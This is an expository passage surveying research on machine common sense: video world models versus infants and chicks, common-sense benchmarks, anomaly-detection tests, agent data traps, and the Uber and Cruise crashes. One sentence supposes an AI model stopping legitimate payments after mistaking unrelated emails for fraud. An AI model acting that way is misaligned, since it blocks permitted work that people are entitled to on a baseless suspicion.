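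A model can also contain information about what is physically possible that doesn't show up in measurements of its surprise. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips, each using the activity of a single layer of V-JEPA 2 or of a model that predicts pixels. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the end. The largest pixel model showed a similar jump, even though Garrido and colleagues had found that such a model did little better than chance when they measured its surprise.

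The classifiers learned from labelled examples of impossible events, which no infant gets. Still, networks may fail some physics tests because they don't use information they have. Munakata's seven-month-olds may have had a similar problem when they noticed impossible events but didn't search for hidden toys.

### Video generators and small differences

If these models only needed more data, large video generators should do well. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of nearly identical pictures that lead to different outcomes. In one pair, for example, the first picture shows a box just far enough over the edge of a table to fall, and the second shows it slightly further in, where it stays put. Each model had to generate a video continuing from each picture.

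A model passes only if it gets both right. Guessing would therefore give 25%, but a model that lets every box fall would get zero. The best model averaged 18%, and on the simulated scenes none got more than about 5%. Scores below 25% suggest that the models often gave both pictures the same future. (A video also counted as wrong if the two AI judges disagreed about what it showed, which lowers the scores somewhat.)

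The researchers then moved objects by equal steps, only some of which crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often when the outcome should have stayed the same as when it should have changed. A chat model that saw the same pictures and answered in words was much more selective, so the pictures contained the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

When Luo and colleagues told the best video model what would happen, its score rose from 18% to 74%. The model could usually generate a video of a falling box, but it couldn't predict from the picture whether the box would fall. They blame the training objective, since a model can learn to produce plausible frames without learning what determines the outcome. That fits the partial version of the reduction claim, in which experience isn't enough unless the learner also has the right objective.

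### Words and actions

People learn about deceit, money and bosses largely through words, which V-JEPA is trained without. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one SAYCam child's video, along with what people said in it. The network learned to match some common words to pictures, and chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, found that this is difficult to extend. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView, with 673 hours of speech, and tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. Both did hardly better than chance. The same kinds of model did much better when trained on a similar number of captioned pictures.

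The researchers think the trouble is that adults seldom describe what a child is looking at. To measure this, they used an existing model to rate how well each remark fits the picture at that moment, then shuffled the remarks and rated them again. The score runs from 0, if shuffling makes no difference, to 1, if it changes everything. Captioned pictures scored 0.92, tutorials 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. A parent might say "we'll be late" while the child looks at a shoe, which doesn't teach the child the word "shoe". Children still learn to talk from such remarks, perhaps because they follow the speaker's eyes or work out what the speaker wants.

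Video also leaves out what children do. Su and colleagues suggested that a learner may have to act to understand objects. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea. The researchers took a model that could already process pictures and text and trained it on pictures of block towers. In one condition, the model proposed how far to move a block and got a score that depended on whether the tower would stand. In the other, they gave it examples of the best move.

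Both methods worked very well on the task the model had practised, but neither reliably helped with related tasks. A model that had learned by trial and error to centre the top block later scored 0.79 out of 1 on judging whether towers were stable, compared with 0.62 for one that had learned from examples. On another pair of tasks, the model that had learned from examples was far better. These results aren't strong evidence against learning by acting, because the model sent one or two numbers and got a score back, whereas a child who knocks over a tower sees it fall, feels the blocks and tries something else.

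### Networks with a chick's experience

The comparison is much cleaner with chicks, because researchers can reproduce nearly everything a chick in a bare chamber has seen. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) builds on an experiment in which each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks had to choose between that object and a new one. They scored 79% when the first object appeared from the familiar angle and 69% when it appeared from new angles.

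The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera around it at random, and collected 10,000 pictures for each condition in which the chicks had been raised. They trained networks on these pictures without labels. The more successful networks learned to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. These networks recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did.

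Lee and colleagues argue that a chick gets more visual data than it seems to, though networks are reputed to need far more data than animals. If a chick's brain learns from one image every tenth of a second, it gets 36,000 images an hour and 864,000 in its first 24 hours of seeing. The networks went through their 10,000 pictures 500 times, with new alterations each time, for a total of five million images, or about what a chick would get in six days at the same rate.

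But the networks had help that the chicks didn't. After the training without labels, the researchers added a final layer and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects. A chick has never seen the second object before the test, and nobody tells it which is which. (In a related study, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) gave the networks pictures of both objects from all 12 angles, much more than any chick saw while growing up.) The alterations also build in the assumption that cropping a picture or changing its colours doesn't change what the object is.

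Without labels, machines did far worse. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) put artificial agents into virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, where they had to learn for themselves to stay near the familiar object. It reports that 87% of the chicks learned to recognise their object from new angles, but only 5% of the machines did, though some machines developed a rudimentary form of imprinting. So a chick's visual experience may contain enough to tell two objects apart, but a learner still needs something that drives it to act on the difference, which chicks inherit in the form of imprinting.

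### What success or failure can prove

Aw and colleagues have come close to showing that a child's experience is enough to learn which things move together and what happens when a hand pushes them, if the routines built into their model count as part of a general way of learning. V-JEPA learned a good deal about object permanence, but mostly from video that no child sees. Neither result rules out that children are born with expectations about how objects behave.

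The recordings also start too late to test the lifetime version fairly. SAYCam begins at six months and BabyView at about five, but Baillargeon found signs of object permanence in some infants of 3½ months. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns mostly from what children see after they may already have the ability. Researchers would need video from the first three months, when babies can't yet sit up and seldom choose what they look at.

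A failure proves less than a success because it has many possible causes, and researchers have to rule them out by changing one thing at a time. If many kinds of model failed when trained on video of what a child sees, but succeeded when they also had a record of the child's movements, that would be good evidence that children learn from acting. If the models failed whatever the researchers added, inborn knowledge would become more likely, though a better model might still succeed.

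The chicks raised with teleporting objects still looked for an object where it had gone, which allows a sharper test. A researcher could train a network on the same four days of video and check where it predicts the object will be. If it predicts that the object will teleport, it has learned the pattern in its data and lacks whatever bias the chicks had. If it instead predicts that the object will be where it went, then a general way of learning, applied to the smooth motion visible in the video, might be enough to explain the chicks' behavior.

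## Tests of everyday judgement in current AI models

The models in the last section learned from a few weeks or months of video, while the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors learn from more text and pictures than anyone could get through in many lifetimes. Researchers have been testing whether machines have common sense for well over a decade.

### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed one of the best-known tests of everyday judgement in 2011. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If you change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same both times, so Levesque thought a machine would have to know something about trophies and suitcases to get both right. He called the pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry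 Winograd, who had published one in 1972.

In a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58% of such questions correctly. Three years later, researchers further trained a pretrained language model on tens of thousands of similar sentences, and it scored about 90% on Levesque's original collection, close to what people score.

Critics then checked whether models could find the right answers from word associations alone. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that this was possible for about one sentence in seven. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, which means that a model that always picks the same noun scores zero instead of half. Scores fell considerably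 under this rule.

A later review, co-written by organisers of the 2016 competition, concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring common sense, because the same systems still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. The giveaways in the questions were real, and anyone could have found them before 2019. This weakens the objection that researchers had said the test required common sense and changed their minds only when machines passed it. The sensible response was to write harder questions, preferably ones where the familiar method leads to the wrong answer.

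SimpleBench, which appeared in 2024, contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions of this kind. In one, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg. The test-taker must work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The best answer is none, because ice melts in a hot pan, although the arithmetic shows that Beth added 20 cubes in all, 11 of them in the third minute.

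Nine people averaged about 84% on SimpleBench. The best model in the autumn of 2024 scored about 42%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) still cites SimpleBench as a test on which the best models do much worse than people. That may no longer be true, since the gap was about eight points a year ago and models have become much stronger since then.

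### What people infer from a picture

Guo and colleagues published their own test in October 2026, with questions about 288 still images and 234 video clips. The answer is never directly visible. For example, you might have to work out whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man has stopped running after a bus. The questions need no specialist knowledge, and the researchers removed any that you could answer just by enlarging part of the picture.

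People wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review cut them to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected most of the others because the answer was already visible or because people might disagree about it. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it includes every point on a short required list. For 71.5% of the tasks, the list has one item. Twenty people answered the same questions under the same conditions.

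The researchers tested 25 models, with up to three attempts at each task. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | All tasks | Images | Video | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
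| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 25) | 21.0 | 23.3 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra without the pictures | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

Social questions, such as what someone intends or who is in charge, were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models. People were unsure of their answers on 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-6 Astra could rarely solve the tasks from their wording alone. Without the pictures, it got only four of the 522 tasks right on all three attempts, and many of its successes were on questions with two possible answers. However, the researchers told it in this condition to say when it didn't have enough information, so its score of 6.6% is probably lower than it could have got by guessing every time.

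### Where an answer goes wrong

One picture shows a diver, some coral and a black fish just above the tallest coral. Can the diver see the fish? To answer, you need to:

1. Find the diver and the fish.
2. See which way the diver is facing, which is to the right.
3. Work out that the fish is behind the diver and to the left.
4. Remember that people can't see what is behind them.

GPT-6 Astra answered that the diver could see the fish, because the fish was in front of the diver with nothing in between. This answer fits the fourth step, which is the part most people would call common sense. The model made its mistake earlier, when it misread either the direction the diver was facing or the position of the fish.

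Another picture shows a small wheeled robot lying upside down, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. The correct answer is that someone has to turn it over, but GPT-6 Sol replied that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels. This looks more like a failure of judgement, though the model may not have detected that the robot was upside down.

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. Claude attributed 53% to perception, such as misreading a direction or a size, and 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implied. Only 5% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Claude worked from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so for cases like the robot it had to guess what the model had seen.

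If these shares held for GPT-6 Astra, perception errors would account for about 25 of the 46 points it lost. Without those errors it would score about 78%, still 15 points below people.

The line between seeing and judging isn't very clear, though. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing the detail that decided the question. The clerk's skill also lies largely in noticing the details that matter in the Friday message. If she had overlooked the request for secrecy, she would have paid, and we would probably call that a mistake of judgement.

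### How much the gap means

The human score is high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the original questions were clear and half were ambiguous. 95% of people would give the author's answer to a clear question, but only 60% would to an ambiguous one, so people would average 77.5%. If the researchers keep only questions on which three independent reviewers agree with the author, 86% of the clear questions remain but only 22% of the ambiguous ones. The average then rises to about 88%, even though people's judgement hasn't changed.

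This selection is no reason to dismiss the result, because a test needs answers that people agree on, and none of the stated rules for keeping a task required a model to fail it. But it does mean that the 93.1% covers only questions with an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and many questions in ordinary life have no such answer.

A few of the reference answers are still debatable. One question is whether two more books would fit in a particular place on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the last book was almost touching the separator. The reference answer is yes, since you could push the other books along and stand them upright. Both answers seem reasonable, depending on whether you are allowed to move the books.

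Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, including those from models made by the same company. This seems to have made little difference. When the researchers had models from OpenAI and Google regrade five of the models, the graders agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and Claude didn't favour itself.

Some models did better when they reasoned more before answering. Guo and colleagues tested three models at different reasoning settings. With one attempt per task, GPT-6 Astra's average score across all tasks rose from about 40% at the medium setting to 50% at the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about two points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely improved. The researchers stress that GPT-6 Astra's score fell 14 points between two of the settings on questions about what had happened before the moment pictured. There are only 50 such questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers and could be chance.

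Giving the models tools helped more. On 388 of the tasks, the researchers ran models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model work in many steps and take actions such as cropping and enlarging a picture. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41% to 58%, though both used at least 12 times as much reasoning. Two OpenAI models gained between five and eight points. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, reached 59%.

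These gains suggest that many failures came from not examining the images closely enough. Tools reduced nearly every kind of perceptual error. The exception was mistaking things that overlap in the picture for things that are lined up in space, because enlarging a flat picture doesn't restore its depth. More video frames also helped. GPT-6 Astra scored about 18 points higher when given up to 500 frames of a clip instead of ten.

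New models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and people is large, but at this rate it may close soon.

### Finding a fault without being told to look

In all of these tests, someone has already asked the question that matters. Nobody asked the clerk whether the Friday message was suspicious.

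Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *CAVE*, collected 309 photographs and screenshots of odd things from Reddit, mostly from groups where people post annoying, confusing or unsafe sights, along with 52 normal ones. They asked eight models to describe anything abnormal in each picture. The score, called F1, penalises both missed faults and false ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{\text{faults found}}{\text{faults found} + \tfrac12(\text{faults missed} + \text{false claims})}$$

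If a picture has one fault and the model names it along with two harmless things, the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. With a plain request, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 51%, and the eight models averaged 37%. When the models were told what the fault was and asked why it was abnormal, about 85% of their explanations were right. They could explain a fault much more often than they could find one. The two figures measure different things, but that alone does not explain such a large difference.

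The models also reported faults that weren't there. GPT-4o, for example, reported a missing chair in a picture where every place had one. The models did better with surprising or dangerous faults than with mild ones, and worse when the fault was in how objects were arranged. All the models date from around 2024, and their successors should do better.

The models in CAVE were told to look for something abnormal. In *LADBench*, Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice a fault without being told to look for one. They used an image generator to make 1,007 pictures with something wrong in them, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road or a toddler feeding an alligator at a zoo. They first sent each picture to the model with no text. If its reply didn't mention the fault, they sent the picture again with the words "There is something wrong with this image. Can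 you detect it?" If that failed too, they gave a hint.

They also tried 100 ordinary photographs taken with a phone. The percentages below combine the first two stages and leave out the hints:

| Model | Found the fault unasked | Found it by the second stage | Claimed a fault in a normal photo, unasked | Claimed one after being told there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 | 73 | 0 | 90 |
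| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 77 | 1 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 78 | 1 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 69 | 3 | 80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29 | 64 | 0 | 54 |

Telling the models that something was wrong helped them find many more faults, but it also led them to invent faults in most of the normal photos.

The likelihood ratio, used earlier for doctors' gut feelings, measures how strongly an alarm indicates a real fault. When nobody had asked about faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the fault in 46% of the faulty pictures and reported a fault in about 1% of the normal ones, a ratio of about 45. That figure rests on a single false alarm, so the true ratio could be very different. When the researchers told the model that there was a fault, it reported one in 70% of the normal pictures. Even if it had also reported one in every faulty picture, the ratio would be only 100/70, or 1.4, which is hardly better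 than the ratio for people's impressions of whether a stranger is lying.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The second prompt was false when it came with a normal photo, and a model that tends to trust its user will look for something to report. The normal photos were often landscapes, which may have been easier than crowded street scenes. A model that receives a picture without any text may notice the fault but assume that the user wants a description, so the unasked score may undercount the faults that models notice. Kondapalli and colleagues chose faults that they thought would be obvious to people, but they give no human scores for comparison.

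### When nothing in the task raises the question

A model working on a task is less free to comment than a model that is sent a picture without any text, which can mention anything in the picture. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested models as agents, which could take many steps and use tools on their own. The agents had to prepare real data for analysis, and the data contained traps.

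One of their examples is a file that lists the members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The file puts all the companies for a given date into one cell, separated by commas, although most such files give each company its own column. An agent that processes the file as if it had the usual layout might read only the first name in each cell and produce a normal-looking table of returns that follows one company instead of 500. Because the program doesn't crash, nobody has a reason to investigate.

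Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether agents miss such traps because they can't see them or because nothing prompts them to look. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, follow a fixed routine of planning, doing the work, checking it and resolving any problems. In the planning stage, they asked it about possible hazards without naming the one in the data. The share of hazards the agent warned about rose from about 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose by about a quarter. Nearly all of the improvement came from the planning stage and fewer formatting errors, while only about 6% came from having the agent criticise and redo its work at the end.

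With this routine, the small model did at least as well as the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. So these agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it until something made them consider the question. The same may be true of people, which is presumably why pilots and surgeons use checklists.

But a warning counted as a success if it contained the right keywords, and neither main score falls when an agent also warns about problems that don't exist. This omission is important given LADBench. Asking an open question about hazards is less leading than stating that there is one, but people would soon stop reading an agent's warnings if it attached ten to every table.

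*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can investigate computer break-ins. The researchers took 25 training cases with 229 questions, many of which gave away part of the answer. For instance, one question was which address had carried out the port scan (a search for ways into a computer). The researchers changed it to whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, from which address. The new version still suggests where to look, but it no longer reveals that a scan took place.

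The best of the 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an average case but completely solved only eight of the 25 cases (32%). A low rate of complete solutions is expected because a case has nine questions on average. An agent that got each question right with probability 0.82, independently of the others, would get all nine right about 17% of the time (0.82⁹). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than this because errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious file also fails every later question about that file.

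Weaker models often relied on the most conspicuous sign. When asked which address was scanning the network, for example, they picked the one that had sent the most data, while stronger models looked for the pattern of connections that a scan produces.

In a second test, agents had to decide whether alarms from security software were real. Jajodia and colleagues report that the models did well overall. But 55 of the 135 alarms were real, a much higher share than a security team normally sees. If a security team used an agent that did well on this test, most of the alarms the agent confirmed could still be false.

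### Patterns and plots that aren't there

A model can also find order in something random. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed a rule except for one number, which was off by one, and some were random. A model succeeded on a random series if it called the series random or gave a rule that fitted.

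| Series | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (8, 9, 10, 11, 12) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal steps with one error (8, 10, 10, 11, 12) | 16% | 52% | 63% | 21% |
| Random (54, 1, 78, 7, 49) | 8% | 52% | 31% | 0% |

When the models failed on random series, they gave rules that didn't fit the numbers, rather than far-fetched rules that did. Like Zador's 2, 4, 6, 8, any five numbers fit some formula, so a model could always have given a correct one. Models that reason at length before answering (o3 and Gemini in the table) did better but still failed often.

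The middle row combines both kinds of error. A model that describes 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 as going up by one each time has reported a pattern that isn't there and missed the number that breaks it. Anyone too ready to see the usual pattern will also overlook exceptions to it. For example, a clerk who sees every request from the director as routine might miss an unusual one.

Ishikawa and colleagues asked for "the regularity", which implies that there is one. Kondapalli's statement that something was wrong with the picture was also leading. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from accepting the question's premise. People do this too, and Ishikawa and colleagues didn't compare the models with people.

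*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks, with 100 people for each task. In one task, participants read about the good and bad deeds of two communities of animals, then chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and eight bad ones, and the smaller had nine and four, so the proportions were the same. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, but the models chose it 15% of the time on average. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models wrongly associate being common with being good.

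That conclusion is too quick. Suppose you know nothing about a community beforehand, and think that any share of good deeds is equally likely. After *k* good deeds out of *n*, the chance that the next one is good is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This comes to 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. The larger community is a slightly better bet, so someone who always takes the better bet would choose it every time. An 85% preference for one side can come from a strong illusion or from a tiny but consistent difference.

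A further test of four of the models is harder to explain in this way. The researchers gave the larger community 16 good deeds and eight bad ones, so that the smaller one was now slightly better by the same formula. The models still chose the smaller one only 22% to 35% of the time. They may have preferred the community they knew more about. Such a preference isn't an illusion, but the evidence about good deeds doesn't support it.

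The third task is closer to the clerk's situation. Participants read two stories in which events might be connected. In one, emails surge before a decision about a promotion, and a coworker may have influenced the result. Participants rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. The tendency to see a connection didn't fade in OpenAI's newer models. GPT-3.5 gave 4.4, GPT-5 gave 5.5 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.2.

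The models' ratings did change with the evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.6 when the promotion decision came before the emails, and rose to 7.0 when records proved that the coworker had interfered. But its average for the ambiguous stories was much closer to 7.0 than to 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating, but it was still 11% higher than people's.

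Guo and colleagues report a similar mistake. They showed GPT-6 Astra a picture of a heap of debris and asked what had caused it. The model replied that an earthquake had probably toppled some gravestones, but the correct answer was that you can't tell from the picture. In an office, a model that jumps to conclusions like this would stop legitimate payments because it mistook two unrelated emails for evidence of fraud. A firm would miss this problem if it tested the model only on real frauds.

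### Whether the tests measure common sense

A model may have seen a test's questions during training. This contamination is hard to avoid for any test that has been on the internet for long, including the Winograd schemas. Some researchers therefore write new questions about old material, as Guo and colleagues did, or use material from after a model's training ended. Jajodia and colleagues checked their results on new security cases, and the ranking of the models stayed about the same.

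In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote a program that generates thousands of short stories from templates. In one version of a story, somebody puts a glass ornament down gently, and in the other they drop it. Both versions have the same possible answers, so a model that always connects glass with breaking gets one of them wrong. On simple stories, a group of 53 people got about 86% right, and GPT-4o came within about three percentage points of them. It did relatively badly on questions about what objects are for and what people intend, and relatively well on questions about feelings. On harder stories that needed two inferences, a separate group of 94 people did worse than the first group, and GPT-4o matched them.

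The same study shows that test scores can easily mislead. GPT-4o got only 59% on questions about background knowledge, such as which of several objects were fragile, though it did well on stories that depended on such knowledge. Those questions also offered the answer "There is not enough information to know", so the low score may reflect too much caution rather than a lack of knowledge. Spelling mistakes in the stories also lowered its score by up to about six points, though spelling has nothing to do with common sense.

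Many older collections also contain bad questions, because their makers took them from websites or paid many people to write them quickly. In 2022 the data company Surge AI found errors in 36% of the questions it checked in HellaSwag, a popular test in which models choose the most likely ending to a short description. If 10% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model with perfect judgement scores 90%, and one that scores 97% must have learned some of the mistakes.

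Even a careful answer key relies on the assumption that people share a right answer. Whiting and Watts tested this assumption with 2,046 people and 4,407 claims. They counted a claim as common sense to the extent that people agreed about it and knew that others agreed. Plainly worded statements of fact about the physical world scored highest. Age and gender made little difference to how much of this common sense a person had, but being good at reading other people did.

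Whiting and Watts also looked for large groups of people who all agreed on a large set of claims, and found hardly any. Agreement shrinks quickly as a group grows. If 20 people each accept the usual view on 90% of claims, and their exceptions are unrelated, all 20 will agree on only about 12% of the claims (0.9²⁰).

The usual method of scoring models against an answer key is questionable outside simple physical matters. A model that disagrees with the key about who should speak first in a meeting may lack common sense, or it may just agree with a different group of people. In 2025 Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting therefore treated each language model as one more person in a survey and scored it by how well it agreed with the others and predicted their opinions. Most of the models scored below the median person, and some small ones did about as well as the largest.

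## AI systems in use when something unusual happens

A test ends once the model has answered, but a self-driving car or an AI agent also has to act. Accident investigators can reconstruct what a car's software detected each tenth of a second, but they only look at cases that went wrong. Fleet statistics also cover ordinary driving but don't explain individual crashes. For AI agents, the main evidence is what companies choose to publish about their own systems.

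### How long it takes to learn to drive

People who think machines learn badly often compare them with teenagers. LeCun wrote in 2022 that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and Sutskever's figure was 10. By contrast, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars have driven over 100 million miles fully autonomously.

Most learner drivers need more than 20 hours. According to Britain's driving agency, learners there take about 45 hours of lessons on average and practise for another 22. California requires drivers under 18 to practise for 50 hours with an adult, on top of six hours with an instructor. At an average of 20 mph, the British learner would cover about 1,300 miles in those 67 hours.

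New drivers also still have a lot to learn when they pass their test. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety calculated in 2017 that American drivers aged 16 and 17 had about four and a half times as many crashes per mile as drivers in their thirties, and about three times as many fatal ones. Dan Mayhew and colleagues found in 2003 that the crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia fell by about 40% over their first seven months. In the same year, James and Scott McKnight examined reports of more than 2,000 crashes by young drivers and found that few involved deliberate risks. Most of the drivers hadn't looked properly, hadn't paid attention or had misjudged the conditions, so the improvement isn't mainly because teenagers stop showing off.

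The fleet's miles are also a poor measure of how much practice a machine needs. Waymo drives many of them to carry paying passengers, and a company needs a long record to prove that its cars are safe. There are about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If a fleet has no deaths in *m* miles, it can claim with 95% confidence to be no worse than this only if

$$e^{-1.26\times10^{-8}\,m}\le 0.05$$

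which takes about 238 million miles. Nobody asks a teenager for such proof.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Someone who has driven 50,000 miles is usually a competent driver, and that is only a two-thousandth of Waymo's total. But before their first lesson, this person had inherited a human brain and spent at least 16 years looking at the world, walking around in it and riding in cars. So we can't tell from the difference in miles how much of the advantage comes from a better way of learning.

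### The 2018 Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified the woman:

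| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changed several times between vehicle and unknown object | Changed between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
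| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors on Uber's self-driving test car detected Elaine Herzberg in time to avoid the 2018 crash that killed her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software used an object's category to predict its path, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane and an unknown object to stay where it was.

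The software could still have worked out from her changing position that she was crossing the road. To estimate a speed, you need at least two positions and the time between them. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it had to start again with a single position.

Within the braking limits Uber had set, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking about two seconds before impact. It classified the situation as an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, it was programmed to wait a full second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The system wasn't designed to brake as hard as it could just to make a crash less severe.

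More driving wouldn't necessarily have helped. Uber's cars had already driven this 11-mile test route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles in all. People who cross in the middle of a road aren't particularly rare either, so this wasn't a case from the far end of the long tail. The problem was mainly the inductive bias that the engineers had built in. Without it, the software could have used the evidence it already had. (Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions.)

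The car also had an ordinary Volvo emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off while it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely needs help, so putting someone in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an abnormal situation.

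### The 2023 Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her for about six metres.

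The main source is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) released, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that much of the analysis is blacked out and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's criticisms of the taxi are therefore more convincing than its excuses, because such a firm has little reason to invent criticisms.

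In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman combined the report's separate timelines. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. About a second after the Nissan struck her, the software stopped tracking her consistently. When she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, it was still speeding up slightly.

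Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. She entered its lane about 6.5 metres ahead, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. If it could brake at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, it needed 3.8 metres to stop, which left about a third of a second to react. This supports Koopman's view that a fast enough computer could have stopped. But Exponent says drivers typically take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard, and in that time the taxi would have travelled 12 metres. A human driver could probably have avoided her only by slowing down earlier, after seeing her stranded in the next lane.

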